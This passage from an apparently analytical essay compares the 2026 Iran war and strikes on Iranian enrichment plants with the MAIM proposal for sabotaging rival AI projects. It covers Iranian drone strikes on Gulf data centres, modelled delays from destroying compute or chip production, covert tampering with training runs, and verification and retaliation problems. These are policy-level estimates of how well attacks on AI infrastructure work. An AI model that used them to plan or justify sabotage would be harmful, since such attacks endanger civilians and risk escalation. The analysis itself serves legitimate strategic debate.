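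Several attempts to end the war have failed. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad broke down within days and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two governments signed an interim agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and that the United States waived sanctions so Iran could sell its oil freely. In early July Iran attacked ships in the strait. AP's *Trump backs away from plan to charge fees* (2026) described the agreement as "in tatters" by 14 July, after new American strikes and Iranian attacks on shipping and American allies. Four days later ABC News (2026) reported that the United States had struck for a seventh consecutive night and that Iran had announced it was suspending its commitments.

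Estimates of deaths in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650, and Lebanon's health ministry counts almost 4,400 dead there. At least 13 American service members died in the first 40 days. The Pentagon put its spending at $48.3 billion as of November. Oil reached $112 a barrel on 22 October, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*, which also quoted an International Monetary Fund forecast that the region's economy would shrink by 4.8 percent in 2026.

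The war was still going on in early December, but less intensely than in the spring. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported on 4 December that Iran had seven conditions for reopening the strait and called them non-negotiable. The American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

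### A contained exchange or a first round

The June 2025 strikes can be read as evidence that a state can bomb a rival's most valued programme without starting a major war. The fighting lasted twelve days, Iran signalled to the United States that its retaliation would be limited, and eight months passed before the next campaign. But those eight months could also have been a pause in a longer conflict.

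Good evidence connects the two campaigns. Brewer argues that the June strikes left Iran weak by removing its near-term option of building a bomb, after Israel had already hobbled its missiles and allies. That weakness, together with the protests and a fear that Iran was rebuilding its forces, led to the larger attack in February. The loss of inspections also contributed, because it helped bring back the sanctions, which worsened the economic crisis behind the protests. The bombing also left the enriched uranium unaccounted for, so the original reason for attacking remained.

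Other causes had little to do with enrichment. Netanyahu lobbied Trump for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leaders. The killing of protesters gave the United States a new grievance, and regime change became more tempting because Iran's government looked close to falling. Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups would have worried Israel even without an enrichment program. The second war might not have happened under a different American president, or without that winter's unrest in Iran.

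The second reading still seems closer to the truth. The June exchange was contained, in that both sides stopped quickly, but it settled very little and made another attack easier. Both campaigns also began during negotiations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use strikes to gain time for an agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained on 6 December that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation partway through, by starting a war or by breaking an agreement. "There is no trust," he said, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). His account is partisan, but a government that holds this view has less reason to make concessions under threat.

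The contrast between the campaigns also suggests why the first stayed small. Brewer argues that Iran responded cautiously in 2024 and 2025 because its enemies could win a conventional war, but that this restrained Iran only while it saw their aims as limited. Once Iran was fighting for its government's survival, it had far less reason to hold back.

### The argument from Osirak

Another objection is that preventive strikes make the target want a bomb more. The standard example is Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed on 7 June 1981. Iraq said the reactor was for science, while Israel believed it was part of a weapons programme.

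Patrick Sullivan, director of the Modern War Institute at West Point, revived the argument shortly before the June 2025 strikes. He used Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Evidence that came to light after the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that the Israeli attack led Saddam Hussein to start a nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. He increased the scientists and money at the site tenfold, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on making a bomb.

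Sullivan adds that there is probably no clear point at which a nuclear programme becomes an imminent threat. A state that waits too long risks a nuclear response, and its intelligence is never certain, so it has an incentive to attack early. Taken far enough, that reasoning would justify bombing a peaceful programme.

The reply is that a state can want a bomb and still fail to get one. Iraq lost its reactor, turned to enriching uranium in secret, and still had no weapon when an American-led coalition bombed its nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam may also have wanted a bomb all along, in which case the attack on the reactor changed his methods more than his aims. The pattern also has an exception in Syria, which never rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007.

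This is a reasonable defence of the Osirak raid, but Iraq failed to get a bomb partly because it invaded Kuwait, which brought on a war unrelated to Osirak. Without that luck, an attacker has to keep watching and be ready to strike again.

It is not yet clear whether the attacks have deterred Iran from building a nuclear weapon. There is no public evidence that it has decided to build one since June 2025, but this is weak reassurance because inspectors are shut out of the bombed sites. Its willingness in June 2026 to dilute its enriched uranium suggests that it would still give up the option of a bomb for enough in return. But two wars in nine months have given Iranians who favour a bomb a much stronger case than before, and Khamenei, who halted the weapons programme in 2003, is dead.

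### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The 2026 war also included the first military strikes on large commercial data centres. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes severe fires, power cuts and further damage during the firefighting. A nearby strike damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the attacks significantly disrupted financial, business and consumer services in the region.

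Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets. According to Egypt Independent, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them by early August, including one in Iran that the United States hit.

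Iran presented the companies as part of the enemy's war effort. The American military does use commercial AI for intelligence analysis, but it is unclear whether the military used these sites. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties to the United States. Vogt and Kollars think Iran was trying to hurt important American companies and their customers, and to threaten more attacks unless it got what it wanted.

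The attacks are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable. Iran damaged three of them in one morning with fairly cheap drones, and one of the three was damaged without a direct hit.

Iran's strikes hit commercial cloud facilities, and the people who lost service were customers of banks and payment companies. These were not maiming attacks, because Iran was not trying to disable a rival's AI project. Nothing suggests that the strikes slowed the training of any advanced model. A better candidate for a maiming attack would be the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which Fortune (2026) says would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

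*Superintelligence Strategy* places physical strikes on datacentres near the top of its escalation ladder. Iran struck datacentres on the second day of a war that was not about AI, in the same wave of retaliation that targeted airports and military bases.

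## What carries over from enrichment plants to AI projects

Iran's drone attacks showed that data centres are easy to damage, but not that the damage would hold back an AI project for long or that the threat of it would stop anyone from starting one. Critics and defenders of MAIM rarely mention Iran, so most of the comparison between enrichment plants and AI projects is inference.

### Rebuilding

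Iran had to replace its centrifuges under sanctions, from a limited supply of parts. AI developers buy their hardware from an industry that delivers more of it every year, so they can recover from sabotage much faster.

A simplified calculation, independent of any published model, shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of the stock without affecting the supply of new chips. Call the stock just before the attack 1. After t years it would have been 3^t without the attack, and with the attack it is 3^t − 0.9. The country is back where it started when 3^t = 1.9, so

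t = ln(1.9) / ln(3) ≈ 0.58 years,

or about seven months. If the stock grew by only 20 percent a year, the same recovery would take three and a half years.

The delay to a future project is shorter still. If a dangerous system needs three times the country's pre-attack stock of chips, the attack delays it by less than three months. At nine times the stock, the delay is about one month, because the lost chips are by then a small part of the total.

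If the attack also stops chip production, the stock stays at a tenth of its old size until the factories are running again. If that takes two years and supply then picks up where it left off, the country regains its old stock about two years and seven months after the attack, but it stays at least two years behind its original schedule, however long it keeps building.

A more detailed model from 2026 gives similar results for the United States and China. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. The modeller started from existing forecasts of chip supply and software progress, estimated each country's share of the world's compute (9 percent for China by the time of an attack), and set a level of effective compute that would be enough for superintelligence. The model then calculates when each country would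 reach that level after various attacks. Losing compute also slows software progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

In the modelled scenarios, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute had little effect on its timeline. Attacks on chip production caused peak delays nearly ten times as long, but only if they came early, because a country has already installed most of the chips it needs by the time its AI models alarm its rivals. Attacking both together mainly kept the strikes effective for longer. A sustained campaign that destroyed 90 percent of new compute every month was much more effective. The modeller estimates that strikes cause a delay of roughly one to five years, but no scenario produced more than three years of delay when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

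The defender can also pool the compute that survives. In the model, a government that gives 90 percent of its remaining and future compute to the leading company, for research only, nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production. The model initially assumes that the company owns a fifth of the country's compute and spends 37 percent of that share on serving customers, so its research uses 12.6 percent of the national total. After an attack that destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, pooling gives the company's research 9 percent of the old total, a loss of less than a third. After some of the weaker attacks, the company could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

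These estimates assume that the defender keeps building data centres on schedule while a rival bombs them. The modeller concedes that private investors and insurers would probably be less willing to continue, which would lengthen the delays unless the government paid. The model covers only attacks on compute, not covert tampering or attacks on staff.

Tampering may not do much better. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice sabotage and could go back to an earlier saved version. The essay adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's projects. This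 slowed both sides, but the writer had yet to see it stop AI development in any game.

Because enriched uranium survived the bombing, the time needed to rebuild Iran's plants was a poor guide to how far Iran was from a weapon. Trained models and algorithms that survived an attack on an AI project would have a similar effect. They are also harder to eliminate than uranium, because a developer can copy them to as many places as it likes, while Iran's uranium is in a limited number of cylinders that somebody could find and remove.

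Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that they never promised permanent denial. They want to delay superintelligence for some years while states negotiate, and one to five years is about the right length. The modeller answers that a delay achieved by sabotage would be a bad time to negotiate, because the attacked state would move its research into protected sites under military control and would have strong reasons to cheat on an agreement made under bombardment. The Iranian case supports this, since Iran responded to the June 2025 strikes by shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites.

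### Visibility and red lines

IAEA inspectors could measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium. The figures had a fixed physical meaning, so an analyst could calculate how much work remained to reach weapons grade. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the automation of AI research, the main development MAIM is meant to deter.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tracks how much its researchers use AI agents, how they divide their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79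 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

It is hard to say where on these scales a rival should attack. MAIM's red line is fully autonomous research by a huge fleet of AIs, and 46 percent of short tasks plainly does not cross it. But the figure had doubled in seven months, and a government that waited for 100 percent might wait too long. That government would also depend on numbers that the company chose to publish and could stop publishing.

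Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes a "salami slicing problem", in which a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A nuclear launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. They add that a state might hide a project in underground data centres or spread it over many sites. Even if the project is in the open, outsiders may not be able to judge how dangerous the resulting AI is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, also argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests.

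The MIRI essay adds that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and better software around it. A foreign intelligence service would have to track these capabilities from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay finds this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can monitor a red line, and it may need the inspections to do so.

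Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) would mean too little to influence anyone. But they think states could start with a rough line and refine it through talks, and use early, mild sabotage as a warning if talks fail. Delaney similarly argues that Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody ever would.

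These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but most of them concern hostile acts, which are easier to recognise than a gradual change in how a company does research. The legal comparison is weaker, because a court can eventually settle what "reasonable" meant. The cyberattack example is also a problem for MAIM, because if a vague nuclear threat keeps rivals from attacking American infrastructure, it might also keep them from sabotaging American AI projects.

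Iran's enrichment level was easy to measure, but knowing it did not settle when to attack. Iran announced 60 percent enrichment in April 2021, and Israel and the United States waited more than four years to bomb the plants. The secret weapons-related work that helped prompt Israel's attack came to light through intelligence rather than inspections. A state that wanted to use MAIM would need equally good intelligence about a rival's AI laboratories. The laboratories' poor security makes this more plausible than it sounds, but a state that could read a company's messages would still have to decide which result was intolerable.

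The MIRI essay proposes to solve this by moving the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see than research progress. But states would have to forgo or postpone many harmless uses of AI, much as a ban on all enrichment would stop Iran from making its own reactor fuel.

### Retaliation

Iran could fire missiles at Israel and later cut off much of the world's oil supply, but it had no nuclear weapons. Sabotaging an AI project in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. So even steps well below missile strikes carry some nuclear risk, and China's leaders might decide they would rather live with American superintelligence than take that risk.

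Within days of MAIM's publication, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a broader case against it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubting that the threat was credible. Mazarr later restated their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack altogether. The 2026 model of strikes on compute requires hitting several dozen targets rather than hundreds, but the modeller considers that enormously difficult too.

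The RAND researchers worried most about instability. Because there would be no obvious moment to attack, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that if one state bids for total power, its rivals will consider sabotage whether or not a doctrine calls for it. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. On this view, talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder can only make things safer.

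A state can attack a rival's program without adopting MAIM, as Israel did when it bombed Iran. But a government that adopts MAIM also has to prepare attacks and persuade its rival that it will carry them out, and those preparations may frighten the rival more than talks between the two governments reassure it.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025, an early version of the RAND study that Clark summarised) relates the pressure for a preventive attack to four variables: the kind of shift in power that a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. These variables help to separate the case of enrichment plants from that of AI projects.

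In June 2025 most of these factors favoured an attack on Iran. Israel considered an Iranian bomb a threat to its survival and was already fighting Iran and its allies. It had destroyed Iran's best air defences the previous autumn, and the United States had bombs that could reach Fordow. The United States and China might expect an even larger shift in power if their leaders came to believe in superintelligence. But an attack on an AI project would probably achieve less and could have far worse consequences, and the two countries are not already at war.

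Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of a preventive war over AI is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The Iranian case fits that pattern because Israel, which is widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, attacked a weaker country that might have ended its monopoly. MAIM relies heavily on the country that is behind attacking the country that is ahead. In the 2026 model, a Chinese attack on American compute is close to infeasible, partly because China depends on some of the same chip supply. Iran may therefore be better evidence of what a leading AI power would do to a challenger than of what would restrain the leader.

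Some of MAIM's critics at RAND would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each disperse and harden its own. He expects superintelligence to come in many uneven steps over a fairly long period, so he thinks no single moment would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Under MAIM, states do nearly the reverse and avoid hardening their projects, so that rivals feel no need to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic.

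Iran's mountain plant at Fordow was beyond the reach of Israel's own weapons, so hardening limited what one attacker could do alone. It did not prevent the attack, because Israel's ally, the United States, had heavier bombs. A state facing a hardened American or Chinese AI project would have no such ally.

### Whether a state would stop

The RAND researchers also doubted that a credible threat would be enough to deter a state. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the work itself or rivals destroy it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well continue, since it might win the race and otherwise loses only the extra money it spends.

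Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can target the most dangerous method instead of AI development in general. A state could then comply by giving up fully automated research and continuing with slower methods that its rivals tolerate. This is a good answer if the slower methods are worth having, as they surely are for a large economy. It is less persuasive if leaders think that automated research is the only way to win and that winning is worth almost anything.

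The MIRI essay takes seriously the possibility that a state will believe it is choosing between permanent dominance and permanent subjection. A delay of a year or two would not deter such a state, so the threat would have to include punishment as well as denial, which makes war more likely. The essay concedes that leaders are often cautious, and that a high chance of wasting a huge investment might deter them even if the gamble looked worthwhile in theory.

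The prospects for bargaining under MAIM look better in the AI case than in the Iranian one. Israel and the United States asked Iran to accept limits that they did not accept themselves. Delaney points out that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably also agree to restrain its own. Each government could then tell its public that it had won a concession from the other.

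Such a deal would still need some assurance that the side that slowed down would be safe afterwards. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself once it had overwhelming power. He mentions the idea of giving an AI rules that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such strict limits.

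Delaney's three estimates, described earlier, show roughly how these doubts combine. Multiplied together, they give his probability, about 25 percent, that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. That figure doesn't cover whether a standoff would last until researchers have made superintelligence safe, which he treats as a further question that depends heavily on verification.

Delaney's figures also imply about a 17 percent chance that Chinese attacks seriously delay American AI and the United States still refuses to back down. His first two figures, 70 and 60 percent, multiply to a 42 percent chance of a serious delay, and he gives the United States a 60 percent chance of backing down after one. So for every three cases in which MAIM works in his limited sense, there are about two in which a nuclear power keeps racing after an effective attack on its AI industry.

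The estimates depend on one another, which could raise or lower the total. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If the United States expects to be attacked and then to give way, its best option may be not to race, or at least not to race "visibly", as Delaney puts it. Iran's secret weapons-related work in 2024 resembled the second option.
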